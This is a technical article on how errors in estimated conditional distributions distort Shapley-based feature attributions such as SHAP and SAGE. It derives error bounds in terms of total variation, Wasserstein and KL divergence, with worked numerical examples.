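# How errors in conditional distributions affect feature attributions, and methods that limit the damage

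## How conditional distributions enter feature attributions

Feature attribution explains a predictive model by giving each input feature a number that measures how much it contributed to the model's prediction or performance. Suppose a bank's model uses income, age and debts to predict a 30% probability of default for one applicant, compared with 10% for the average applicant. An attribution divides the extra 20 percentage points among the three features. Analysts use attributions to explain individual decisions, check whether a model relies on attributes such as sex, and choose variables to study further.

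Most models cannot run with an input missing, so measuring a feature's contribution requires a stand-in for its absence. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, 2020) showed that 26 existing explanation methods work by simulating the removal of features. This usually means averaging the prediction over values that the removed features might have had. Many methods take those values from the conditional distribution of the removed features given the remaining ones. Outside of simulations, analysts don't know this distribution exactly, so they estimate it, and errors in the estimate affect the attribution scores.

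### Coalitions, value functions and Shapley values

Let $x=(x_1,\dots,x_d)$ be the input, $f(x)$ the prediction and $D$ the set of all $d$ features. A coalition $S$ is the set of features treated as known, while the rest, $\bar S$, are removed. The value function $v(S)$ is the model's average prediction when only the features in $S$ are known. So $v(D)=f(x)$, and $v(\varnothing)$ is the average prediction $\mathbb E[f(X)]$, where $X$ is a random input from the population.

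The most common way to turn these values into scores is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players:

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The formula is less forbidding than it looks. Reveal the features one at a time in a random order, note how much $v$ changes when feature $j$ arrives, and average that change over all possible orders. With two features there are two orders, and

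$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1\})-v(\varnothing)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1,2\})-v(\{2\})\bigr].$$

The changes in any one order add up to $v(D)-v(\varnothing)$, so their averages over all orders do too. The Shapley values of one prediction therefore sum to $f(x)$ minus the average prediction.

Shapley's scheme is the only one that satisfies a short list of fairness conditions, for example that a player who adds nothing to any coalition receives nothing. These conditions apply to $v$, while users want to understand the model $f$, so uniqueness is a weaker reason to trust the scores than writers on explanation often suggest. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) showed that different ways of building $v$ from the same $f$ give very different scores, even though each set of scores is the unique Shapley solution for its own $v$.

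### Three ways to remove a feature

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list three standard constructions:

- Fixed baseline: replace the removed features by the values in one chosen reference input $x'$, so that $v(S)=f(x_S,x'_{\bar S})$.
- Marginal removal, also called interventional: average over the removed features while ignoring the known ones, $v(S)=\mathbb E[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})]$.
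- Conditional removal, also called observational: average over the removed features given the known ones, $v(S)=\mathbb E[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]$.

Marginal and conditional removal agree when the features are independent, but features in real data rarely are. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a small example of how much the two can differ. Two features are both 0 or both 1, with probability ½ each, and the model $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$ returns the first. The calculation below uses the input $(1,1)$ and the fixed baseline $(0,0)$.

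| Removal rule | $v(\varnothing)$ | $v(\{1\})$ | $v(\{2\})$ | $v(\{1,2\})$ | $\phi_1$ | $\phi_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Marginal | ½ | 1 | ½ | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| Conditional | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 | ¼ | ¼ |

The baseline row compares this input with one particular alternative, so the scores sum to $f(x)-f(x')$ instead of $f(x)$ minus the average output. The scores also depend on the alternative. For $f=x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, they are ½ and ½ against the baseline $(0,0)$, but 0 and 1 against $(1,0)$. In the marginal row, feature 2 scores zero because changing it alone does not change the output. In the conditional row, it scores the same as feature 1 because the two features always match, so knowing only that $x_2=1$ is enough to determine that the output is 1.

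A linear model shows where the conditional distribution comes in. Let $f(x)=\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2$, where both features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$. Marginal removal gives $\phi_1=\beta_1x_1$. For conditional removal, Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, derives

$$\phi_1=\beta_1x_1+\frac{\rho}{2}\,(\beta_2x_1-\beta_1x_2).$$

The formula assumes that the average of one feature, given the other, is a linear function of the other, as it is for Gaussian data. The score depends on the correlation $\rho$, which is a property of the data, not the model. With $\beta_1=0$, $\beta_2=2$, $\rho=0.8$ and $x_1=1$, feature 1 gets a score of 0.8 even though the model doesn't use it.

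### The case for each rule

Janzing and colleagues defend marginal removal on causal grounds. They separate the features of a person in the world from the numbers that somebody feeds into a program. How age and income influence each other in the world may be a hard question. How the program's inputs produce its output is an easy one, since every input is a direct cause of the output. To measure such an influence one sets the input by hand and leaves the other inputs to vary as they usually do. Causal inference has a notation for this, the do-operator, and in that notation

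$$\mathbb E[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)]=\mathbb E[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})],$$

which is exactly marginal removal. Conditioning on $X_1=x_1$ also shifts the distribution of $X_2$, so the influence of $X_2$ leaks into the score of $X_1$. Sundararajan and Najmi draw out what this could do to a fairness audit: a model that makes no use of a protected feature may still show a large score for it. Rozenfeld adds that with two features the conditional scores are the average of two sets of causal scores, one computed as if $X_1$ caused $X_2$ and the other as if $X_2$ caused $X_1$.

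Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, argue for conditional removal on the grounds that $v(S)$ should be the best estimate of the model's prediction given only $x_S$. Under squared error, that estimate is the conditional expectation. Marginal removal also feeds the model inputs that could not occur. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, give the example of an engineered feature $X_3=X_1X_2$. Drawing $X_3$ independently of the other two features almost certainly breaks this equation. The training data do not constrain the model's output at such points, but the average still includes it.

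Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it with a penalty on its dependence on sex. The original and fine-tuned networks made identical predictions on 98.5% of the data. The marginal score for sex in the fine-tuned network was zero, while conditional scores were similar for both networks. The interpretation of this result depends on what "using" a feature means. A defender of marginal removal can argue that the fine-tuned network ignores its sex input, while an auditor worried about the people affected will point out that their predictions hardly changed.

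Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between marginal and conditional scores depends on the use. In a logistic regression of loan defaults, they reset each applicant's highest-scoring features to the average, and the predicted risk fell much faster when they chose the features by marginal rather than conditional scores. This was almost guaranteed, because a feature's marginal score in a linear model is the change produced by resetting it to its mean. They also used gene expression data from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Ranking the genes by conditional scores recovered more of those 40 than ranking them by marginal scores did, because a sparse regression tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and conditional removal gives some of the credit back to the others.

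Practice is also divided. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional form as standard. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, treats the two forms as answers to different questions and notes that recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used program for tree-based models, default to the marginal form. Some of the confusion goes back to *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, the best-known family of Shapley attributions. It defined the scores with conditional expectations and then approximated these by assuming that the features are independent, which amounts to marginal removal. The resulting number has no error from a conditional distribution when used as a marginal score, because marginal scores don't use one, but it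 can be badly wrong as an estimate of a conditional score, because the conditional distribution it assumes is false whenever the features are dependent.

Conditional removal requires estimating a separate conditional distribution for every coalition of features, and $d$ features have $2^d$ coalitions, about a million for 20 features. Some of the experiments that favour conditional removal did not require this estimation. Frye and colleagues tested marginal and conditional removal on synthetic outliers whose true explanation they knew. Marginal scores picked out the wrong features in a quarter of cases at the lowest noise level and in two-thirds at the highest. Conditional scores did far better, but they were computed from the exact distribution, which the experimenters had specified themselves.

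### From single predictions to global importance

The scores so far are local: they explain one prediction. Global importance describes a feature's role across the population, and the version that matters most for this subject is SAGE (Shapley additive global importance), from Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*. It replaces the prediction by predictive performance. Let $f_S(x_S)=\mathbb E[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]$ be the model restricted to the features in $S$, let $Y$ be the true outcome and let $\ell$ be a loss such as squared error. Then

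$$v_f(S)=\mathbb E\bigl[\ell(f_\varnothing,Y)\bigr]-\mathbb E\bigl[\ell(f_S(X_S),Y)\bigr]$$

is the loss that knowing $S$ saves compared with always predicting the average. SAGE values are the Shapley values of $v_f$, and they sum to the saving from all the features together. In the example of the two matching features, with $Y=X_1$ and squared error, predicting ½ every time costs ¼ and knowing either feature removes the whole cost, so each gets ⅛. Marginal removal would give ¼ to the first and 0 to the second.

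When the model is optimal and the loss is cross-entropy, $v_f(S)$ equals the mutual information between $Y$ and $X_S$, which is how much knowing $X_S$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. This makes SAGE attractive for learning about data as well as models, but the equality depends on the conditional distribution. Covert and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges to the right values if it samples from the correct conditional distribution, but in practice they sample from the marginal one. Gnasso keeps conditional removal but measures the squared gap between $f_S$ and the full prediction $f$ instead of the loss against $Y$, so the scores sum to the variance of the predictions.

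People often look for features with a global score of zero, because a zero suggests that the feature is dispensable. *Null importance* (2026) warns that the meaning of a zero depends entirely on the value function. If $v$ is the predictive performance of the best possible model, an extra feature can never lower it, so a zero average means that the feature added nothing to any coalition. If $v$ is an average prediction, a feature may raise it in one coalition and lower it in another, so a zero average can also result from contributions that cancel.

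### Two errors that look alike

Suppose the model outputs a probability for a class $y$. Frye and colleagues write the value function of a perfect model as

$$p(y\mid x_S)=\int p(x_{\bar S}\mid x_S)\;p(y\mid x_S,x_{\bar S})\,dx_{\bar S}.$$

Both factors under the integral are conditional distributions that an analyst can only approximate in practice. A conditional sampler, a fitted procedure that draws values for the removed features, approximates $p(x_{\bar S}\mid x_S)$, the distribution of those features given the known ones. The model's output approximates $p(y\mid x)$, the distribution of the outcome given all the features.

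A made-up example shows why it matters whether the error is in the conditional distribution or in the model. Feature 1 is known to be 1, and feature 2 is removed. Feature 2 equals 1 with probability 0.8, and the outcome has probability 0.9 if it does and 0.4 if it does not. The correct value is $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.4=0.80$. With a correct model, a sampler that sets feature 2 to 1 with probability 0.5 gives 0.65. With a perfect sampler, a model that outputs 0.7 where it should output 0.9 gives 0.64. The two results are nearly equal, but 0.64 correctly explains this model, including its error, and is wrong only about the real outcome, while 0.65 is wrong about both. Calibrating the model's probabilities better would not fix the 0.65, because the error is in the sampler's distribution, which is not part of the model.

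### Misspecification and sampling noise

A fitted sampler can introduce error through sampling noise or misspecification. Sampling noise is the error from having finite data and averaging over a finite number of draws, and it shrinks as either grows. Misspecification means the family of distributions used for estimation does not contain the true one, so more data does not remove the resulting error.

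Suppose $X_1$ is standard normal and $X_2=X_1^2$. The two features have zero correlation, so an analyst who fits a joint Gaussian distribution will conclude that they are unrelated. When $X_1=2$, $X_2$ is 4, but the fitted distribution gives it a mean of about 1. More data doesn't correct this error, because the estimate varies around 1 with a hundred rows and is very close to 1 with a million.

Gnasso gives the general form of this for copulas, which describe the dependence between features separately from their individual distributions. If the chosen family of copulas does not include the true copula, the estimate converges to the closest member of the family, and the importance score converges to a "pseudo-true" value. As the sample grows, the confidence interval narrows around that value and may exclude the correct one.

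The problem remains even if the analyst makes no assumptions about the distribution's form. Sundararajan and Najmi consider using the training data as the distribution and averaging the model's output over the rows that match $x$ on the known features. If every feature value in $x$ is unique, as is typical of continuous measurements, the only matching row is $x$. Every non-empty coalition then has the value $f(x)$, so all features receive identical scores regardless of the model.

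### Measuring how wrong a distribution is

We need a measure of an error's size to say how much damage it does. Three measures recur in this literature. To illustrate them, suppose a removed feature is 0 or 1 with probability ½ each, but the fitted sampler draws 1 with probability 0.7.

Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. Here it is $0.7-0.5=0.2$.

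Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the expected log ratio of the true density to the approximating one. Here it is $0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.7}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.3}\approx0.087$. It is not symmetric, and swapping the two distributions gives 0.082. It is infinite if the sampler gives zero probability to something that can happen.

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one into the other. Here a mass of 0.2 moves from 1 to 0, so the distance is $0.2\times1=0.2$. If the feature took the values 0 and 100 instead, the distance would be 20, but the other two measures would not change.

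Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation distance by $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, which is 0.209 in this example, so a small KL divergence guarantees a small total variation distance. In general, a small total variation distance does not guarantee a small Wasserstein distance, or vice versa. *Quantitative bounds for Markov chain convergence* (2011) gives an example of each case. In the first, a distribution has probability $1/n$ at the point $n$ and the rest at 0. For $n=1000$, its total variation distance from a point mass at 0 is only 0.001, but its Wasserstein distance is 1. In the second, a density on $[0,1]$ oscillates around the uniform density. As the oscillations get faster, the Wasserstein distance between the two approaches 0, but the total variation distance stays near 0.32.

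Which measure to use depends on the model. *Fundamentals of Stein's method* (2011) defines both total variation and Wasserstein distance as the largest gap between a function's expected values under two distributions, taken over a class of functions. Total variation uses functions that are 1 on some event and 0 elsewhere, and Wasserstein distance uses functions whose slope never exceeds 1. A value function is the expected value of $f$ over the removed features, so total variation suits models with bounded output, such as a tree ensemble that jumps at its thresholds, and Wasserstein distance suits models whose output changes gradually with the input.

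## How an error in a conditional distribution changes a score

When a fitted conditional distribution is wrong, the value $v(S)$ computed from it is usually wrong too, and the error passes into every score that uses $v(S)$. *Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* (2021) reviewed estimators of conditional Shapley values and found no rigorous error analysis. Researchers have since derived most of the inequalities such an analysis needs, often while studying other problems, such as shifts in the data.

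### From the distribution to the value function

Fix an input $x$ and a coalition $S$. Let $p$ be the true density of the removed features given $x_S$, and let $q$ be the density from which the fitted sampler draws. Using $q$ instead of $p$ shifts the value function by

$$\Delta(S)=\int f(x_S,x_{\bar S})\,\bigl[q(x_{\bar S}\mid x_S)-p(x_{\bar S}\mid x_S)\bigr]\,dx_{\bar S}.$$

The integral multiplies the density error by the model's prediction, so the same sampler can be harmless for one model and bad for another. If $f$ doesn't depend on the removed features, it comes out of the integral. Both densities integrate to 1, so $\Delta(S)=0$ however bad $q$ is. If $f$ is linear, only the conditional means matter:

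$$\Delta(S)=\sum_{k\in\bar S}\beta_k\,(\hat m_k-m_k),$$

where $m_k$ is the true mean of feature $k$ given $x_S$ and $\hat m_k$ is the sampler's. A sampler with the right means but the wrong spread or tails causes no error at all in a linear model. Wrong means can be costly. In the earlier example with $X_2=X_1^2$, a Gaussian fit put the mean of $X_2$ at about 1 when it should have been 4, so a linear model with coefficient 1 on $X_2$ gets a value that is too low by 3.

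Analysts rarely know $q-p$ in enough detail to evaluate the integral. If they have some idea of its overall size, they can still bound the result, provided that the model's output has a limit. Suppose $|f|\le B$. Then

$$|\Delta(S)|\le\int|f|\,|q-p|\,dx_{\bar S}\le B\int|q-p|\,dx_{\bar S}=2B\cdot\mathrm{TV}(p,q).$$

The factor 2 appears because total variation distance is half the area between the two densities. Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations*, proved the inequality for conditional dependence, a curve that shows the average prediction at each value of the chosen features, so each point on it is a $v(S)$. They studied shifts in data and tampering by attackers, but the inequality holds for any two distributions, including a true one and a fitted one.

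The bound is often looser than it needs to be. Adding a constant to $f$ changes $B$ but not $\Delta(S)$, so one can first centre the predictions around zero. This gives

$$|\Delta(S)|\le R\cdot\mathrm{TV}(p,q),$$

where $R$ is the gap between the highest and lowest prediction as the removed features vary and $x_S$ stays fixed. For a model that outputs probabilities, $2B$ is 2, while $R$ is at most 1 and may be far smaller. Take the earlier example in which a removed feature equals 1 with probability 0.8, the sampler uses 0.5, and the prediction is 0.9 or 0.4. The total variation distance is 0.3 and $R=0.5$, so the bound is 0.15, which is exactly the error found there ($0.80-0.65$). With $B=0.9$, the cruder version gives 0.54.

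The match is exact because the removed feature has only two values. Baniecki and colleagues use a model where the match is no longer exact: $f(x_1,x_2)$ is 1 if the two features have the same sign and 0 otherwise. If the features are independent and $x_1=1$, then $v(\{1\})$ is the probability that $X_2$ is positive. If $X_2$ is uniform on $[-1,1]$ but the sampler draws uniformly from $[-1,3]$, this value rises from ½ to ¾. The total variation distance is ½ and $R=1$, so the bound allows a shift of ½, twice the actual one. The actual shift is smaller because some of the misplaced mass moved between points where the model's output is the same.

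Bounded predictions also limit the damage. If a model outputs probabilities and the true $v(S)$ is 0.5, no sampler can move the estimate more than 0.5 away from it. As Baniecki and colleagues note, the bound of $2B\cdot\mathrm{TV}$ is therefore uninformative in this case once the total variation distance exceeds 0.25.

In practice the analyst averages over a finite number $K$ of draws from $q$, which adds sampling noise. For models with outputs between 0 and 1, *Energy-Based Model for Accurate Estimation of Shapley Values in Feature Attribution* (2024) bounds the expected absolute error in $v(S)$ by

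$$\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2K}}+\varepsilon_2,$$

where $\varepsilon_2$ depends on the ratio between the estimated and true conditional densities. The noise term is 0.125 for 100 draws and 0.0125 for 10,000. Extra draws do nothing to $\varepsilon_2$, which the theorem describes only as a small positive number. The range bound gives it a definite size, since for such a model this part of the error cannot exceed $\mathrm{TV}(p,q)$.

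### Models that change gradually

A different bound applies if $f$ is $L$-Lipschitz, meaning that moving the removed features by a distance $t$ changes the prediction by at most $Lt$. Pair each draw from the true distribution with a draw from the fitted one. The two predictions in a pair differ by at most $L$ times the distance between the draws, so the two averages differ by at most $L$ times the average distance. This is true for every way of forming the pairs, including the one with the smallest average distance, which is the Wasserstein distance $W$ by definition. So

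$$|\Delta(S)|\le L\cdot W(p,q).$$

This inequality follows from Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality. *Interpretive Efficiency* (2025) uses it to bound how much a measure of data usefulness changes when the data shift. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025), which is about tracing predictions to training examples, treats the worst change over all distributions within distance $\varepsilon$ as exactly $\varepsilon$ times the Lipschitz constant $L$. This equality holds for a linear function on an unbounded space, because a distribution can move all its mass in the steepest direction. It can't hold for every $\varepsilon$ if the function's values stay between 0 and 1, because the change can never exceed 1, so for such a model $L\varepsilon$ is only an upper limit.

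Wasserstein distance, unlike total variation distance, takes account of where two distributions differ, as *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) notes. This matters most for strongly dependent features, because their conditional distributions are narrow. Suppose one of two standard normal features is removed, and the sampler gets its conditional mean wrong by 0.2 but its spread right. With a correlation of 0.8, the conditional standard deviation is 0.6 and the total variation distance between the true and sampled distributions is 0.13. With a correlation of 0.99, the standard deviation is only 0.14 and the total variation distance is 0.52. The Wasserstein distance is 0.2 in both cases.

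The higher correlation does not increase the error in $v(S)$ for a model whose output changes slowly, but it can increase it greatly for a decision tree. If the tree jumps from 0 to 1 halfway between the true mean and the sampler's mean, the error equals the total variation distance, which is 0.13 at the lower correlation and 0.52 at the higher one. The Wasserstein bound does not apply to the tree because a function that jumps has no finite $L$. Neural networks usually have a finite $L$, but Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, warn that computing it for realistic networks takes a lot of computation.

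### From the value function to the score

Every score considered so far is a weighted sum of the values $v(S)$:

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq D}A_{jS}\,v(S).$$

For the Shapley value, the coalitions that contain $j$ have positive weights that add up to 1, and the others have negative weights that add up to $-1$, because the score is an average of differences. The error in the score is the same weighted sum of the shifts $\Delta(S)$, so

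$$|\hat\phi_j-\phi_j|\le 2\max_S|\Delta(S)|.$$

The error cannot quite reach this limit. To do so, the sampler would have to overstate the value of every coalition that contains $j$ and understate the value of every coalition that does not, all by the same amount. But the full coalition has no error because no features are missing from it, and the empty coalition's value is just the average prediction, which the analyst can compute from the data without any conditional distribution. These two coalitions have weights of $1/d$ and $-1/d$, so excluding them lowers the factor from 2 to $2-2/d$, which is 1 for two features and 1.8 for ten.

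Some errors cancel completely. Suppose that the shift depends only on how many features are in the coalition, so that $\Delta(S)=e_k$ whenever $|S|=k$. In a random order, feature $j$ is equally likely to arrive at each position, so its score changes by

$$\frac1d\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}(e_{k+1}-e_k)=\frac{e_d-e_0}{d}=0.$$

A sampler that overstates the value of every partial coalition by 0.05 leaves all the Shapley values correct. The Shapley values become wrong only when the errors differ between coalitions of the same size.

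Because scores are linear in $v$, errors from different causes add up. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations*, use this to split the total error in two. Let $\hat v_N$ be the value function estimated from $N$ rows and $\hat v_\infty$ its limit as $N$ grows. Then

$$\phi(\hat v_N)-\phi(v)=\bigl[\phi(\hat v_N)-\phi(\hat v_\infty)\bigr]+\bigl[\phi(\hat v_\infty)-\phi(v)\bigr].$$

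They call the first bracket observation bias and the second structural bias. Structural bias is the effect of misspecification on the score.

Other ways of combining coalitions respond differently to errors in $v$. Leave-one-out scores use a single difference, $v(D)-v(D\setminus\{j\})$. The Banzhaf value, another idea from game theory, is the plain average of $v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)$ over all coalitions without $j$. Lin and colleagues compare how much each rule can amplify a change in $v$. They were studying changes to the input and the model, and they assumed that every conditional average was exact. But their lemmas about the combining step accept any two vectors $v$ and $v'$, so $v'$ can just as well come from a wrong conditional distribution. The lemmas give two limits on the length of the vector of score errors:

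$$\|Av-Av'\|_2\le\|A\|_{1,\infty}\,\|v-v'\|_\infty,\qquad \|Av-Av'\|_2\le\|A\|_2\,\|v-v'\|_2.$$

The left bound uses the largest shift in any coalition. Its norm comes from summing the absolute weights in each score, squaring these sums, adding the squares and taking the square root. The right bound uses the length of the vector of shifts, and its norm, the spectral norm, is the largest factor by which $A$ can stretch a vector.

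| Rule | $\lVert A\rVert_{1,\infty}$ | $\lVert A\rVert_2$ | $\lVert A\rVert_2$ for 10 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | $2\sqrt d$ | $\sqrt{d+1}$ | 3.32 |
| Shapley | $2\sqrt d$ | $\sqrt{2/d}$ | 0.45 |
| Banzhaf | $2\sqrt d$ | $2^{1-d/2}$ | 0.06 |

The left-hand norm is $2\sqrt d$ for any linear rule that keeps each score between the feature's smallest and largest contributions, but the spectral norm varies among these rules. Among those that also give equal scores to features with equal contributions, Banzhaf has the smallest spectral norm and leave-one-out the largest. Among those whose scores instead sum to $v(D)-v(\varnothing)$, the Shapley value has the smallest spectral norm, and the largest is at most $\sqrt{2+2\cos(\pi/(d+1))}$, which is just under 2.

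With ten features and every $v(S)$ off by $\varepsilon$, the spectral norms in the last column of the table give a tighter limit than the left-hand inequality only for Banzhaf. Ten features have 1,024 coalitions, so the vector of shifts has length $32\varepsilon$. Multiplying this length by the spectral norms gives limits of $106\varepsilon$ for leave-one-out, $14\varepsilon$ for Shapley and $2\varepsilon$ for Banzhaf, while the left-hand inequality gives $6.3\varepsilon$ for all three.

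Averaging over many coalitions helps most when their errors are unrelated. Suppose the estimated $v(S)$ has no noise for the full and empty coalitions and independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ for every other coalition. With ten features, the noise in a score then has a standard deviation of about $0.16\sigma$ for Shapley, $0.06\sigma$ for Banzhaf and $\sigma$ for leave-one-out. Averaging helps less with errors from misspecification. A sampler that understates the dependence between two features will tend to do so in many coalitions that contain one and not the other, so the resulting errors share a cause and need not average out.

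A bad sampler has a limited effect on leave-one-out scores, even though the method looks worst in the table. Leave-one-out uses only $d$ estimated averages, each with one feature removed, and the error in a score equals the shift in one of them. Its worst-case factor is therefore 1, lower than Shapley's $2-2/d$ when there are more than two features. However, leave-one-out scores are often tiny for dependent features because the remaining features make up for the missing one, so a modest absolute error can be large compared with the score.

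### Misspecification moves credit between features

Shapley values sum to $v(D)-v(\varnothing)$ whichever sampler the analyst uses, so if the average prediction is right, a bad sampler only shifts credit between features, and the errors in the scores add up to zero. The analyst therefore cannot detect a bad sampler by checking that the scores add up to the prediction minus the average. That check would reveal an error of $e$ in the average prediction, which changes every score by $-e/d$.

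Suppose that two standard normal features have correlation $r$, the model is $f=2x_1$, and the input is $(1,1)$. The average of $X_1$ given $X_2=1$ is $r$, so $v(\varnothing)=0$, $v(\{1\})=2$, $v(\{2\})=2r$ and $v(\{1,2\})=2$. The scores are

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(2-0)+\tfrac12(2-2r)=2-r,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(2r-0)+\tfrac12(2-2)=r.$$

If the correlation is 0.8 but the analyst estimates it as 0.6, the scores change from $(1.2,\,0.8)$ to $(1.4,\,0.6)$. They sum to 2 in both cases, but feature 2's score falls by a quarter. Because the model doesn't use feature 2, that feature's score equals the estimated correlation, so any error in the estimate changes the score by the same amount.

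In this example, the Wasserstein bound is close to the actual shift in $v(\{2\})$. Given $X_2=1$, the true distribution of $X_1$ has mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.6, while the fitted one has mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.8. The Wasserstein distance between them is 0.233 and $L=2$, so $v(\{2\})$ can shift by at most 0.47, and it shifts by 0.4. Each score changes by half as much because $v(\{2\})$ has weight $\frac{1}{2}$ in one score and $-\frac{1}{2}$ in the other.

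Binary features behave in the same way. Let $f=x_1$, let the input be $(1,1)$, and let $X_1$ equal 1 with probability 0.5 overall and 0.9 when $X_2=1$. An analyst who estimates the 0.9 as 0.8 gets these results:

| | $v(\varnothing)$ | $v(\{1\})$ | $v(\{2\})$ | $v(\{1,2\})$ | $\phi_1$ | $\phi_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Fitted distribution | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

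The total variation distance is 0.1. With $B=1$, the general bounds allow a shift of 0.2 in $v(S)$ and 0.4 in a score, which is more than either score. Using the range of the predictions halves the bound on the score to 0.2. Leaving out the full and empty coalitions, whose values are exact, halves it again to 0.1. The value $v(\{1\})$ is also exact because the model needs only feature 1, which lowers the bound to 0.05, the change that actually occurs. An analyst who knows which coalition values can be wrong may therefore get a much more useful bound than the general one.

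The same error distorts leave-one-out scores more. Feature 1's score is $1-0.9=0.1$ under the true distribution and $1-0.8=0.2$ under the fitted one, so it doubles. Feature 2's score stays at zero, so the total also doubles, which is possible because leave-one-out scores have no fixed sum.

A wrong distribution can also leave the scores untouched. For a model that adds two dependent features with mean zero, a formula in *Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* gives feature 1 the score

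$$\phi_1=x_1+\tfrac12\bigl(\mathbb E[X_2\mid X_1=x_1]-\mathbb E[X_1\mid X_2=x_2]\bigr).$$

With the same model and sampler, an error in the estimated correlation can leave one person's scores exactly right and make another's wrong, because the two conditional means enter each score with opposite signs. For standard normal features with correlation $r$, both means are $r$ at $(1,1)$ and cancel, so each feature scores 1 whatever correlation the analyst uses. At $(1,-1)$ the scores are $1+r$ and $-(1+r)$, so estimating a correlation of 0.8 as 0.6 changes them from $\pm1.8$ to $\pm1.6$.

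Credit can move even to a feature that is independent of both the other features and the outcome. Zhao and colleagues consider the model $f=10x_2$ with two independent standard normal features, 100 rows of data and an outlier at $(5,1)$ that they want to explain. The correct scores are 0 for $x_1$ and 10 for $x_2$. Suppose an analyst estimates $v(\{1\})$ by averaging the predictions over the rows with $x_1=5$. The outlier is the only such row, so the estimate is 10 instead of 0. If the average prediction is 0, each feature then scores 5.

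Errors in a conditional distribution can also shift global importance from one feature to another. In a simulation by Gnasso that used the wrong family of copulas, the average errors for the two dependent features were $-0.109$ and $+0.094$.

### KL divergence and unusual inputs

Fitting a distribution by maximum likelihood leads, with enough data, to the member of the chosen family with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. It would therefore be convenient to have a bound in terms of that divergence. Pinsker's inequality provides one for a single coalition and input:

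$$|\Delta(S)|\le R\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(\cdot\mid x_S)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid x_S)\bigr)}.$$

For the binary features above, the divergence between probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 is 0.037, which gives a bound of 0.135 on an actual shift of 0.1. Because the bound depends on the square root of the divergence, halving the bound requires cutting the divergence to a quarter. Pinsker's inequality can also be extremely loose for strongly dependent features. Lin and colleagues used it to bound the effect of input changes with two perfectly correlated Gaussian features and got an infinite bound, though the attributions they measured changed by finite amounts.

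Gnasso derives a bound of this kind for global importance. The value function is $V(S)=-\mathbb E[(f(X)-v(S))^2]$. Let $C^\star$ be the true copula and $C^\dagger$ the closest copula in the analyst's family. Let $M$ be a limit on $|f|$, and let $L_v$ be a constant such that changing a conditional distribution by a total variation distance $t$ changes $v(S)$ by at most $L_vt$. The importance of feature $j$ under the two copulas then differs by at most

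$$4M\,(2M+L_v)\,\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(C^\star\,\|\,C^\dagger)}.$$

As above, the proof bounds the change in each $V(S)$ by total variation distances, uses Pinsker's inequality to replace those with KL divergences, and adds up the changes with the Shapley weights. Gnasso assumes that $L_v$ exists, which is always true for a bounded model because the inequality of Baniecki and colleagues gives $L_v=2M$.

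The theorem is more useful for showing that the error is at most of the order of the square root of the divergence than for giving a numerical margin. For a model that outputs probabilities, centred so that $M=\tfrac12$, the bound is $4\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. At a divergence of 0.01 this is 0.57, but the importances of all the features together cannot exceed 0.25, the largest variance that such predictions can have. To bring the bound down to 0.025, a tenth of that maximum, the divergence would have to be about 0.00002.

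A further limitation concerns individual predictions. The divergence in Gnasso's theorem compares joint distributions, but $v(S)$ uses a conditional one. The chain rule for KL divergence connects them:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\mathrm{KL}(p_S\,\|\,q_S)+\mathbb E_{X_S\sim p}\Bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(\cdot\mid X_S)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid X_S)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

On the left, $p$ and $q$ are the joint distributions of all the features, and $p_S$ and $q_S$ are those of the known features alone. No term is negative, so the conditional divergence averaged over $X_S$ cannot exceed the joint divergence. The divergence at a particular $x_S$ can be far larger, up to $1/\pi$ times the joint divergence if that value occurs with probability $\pi$.

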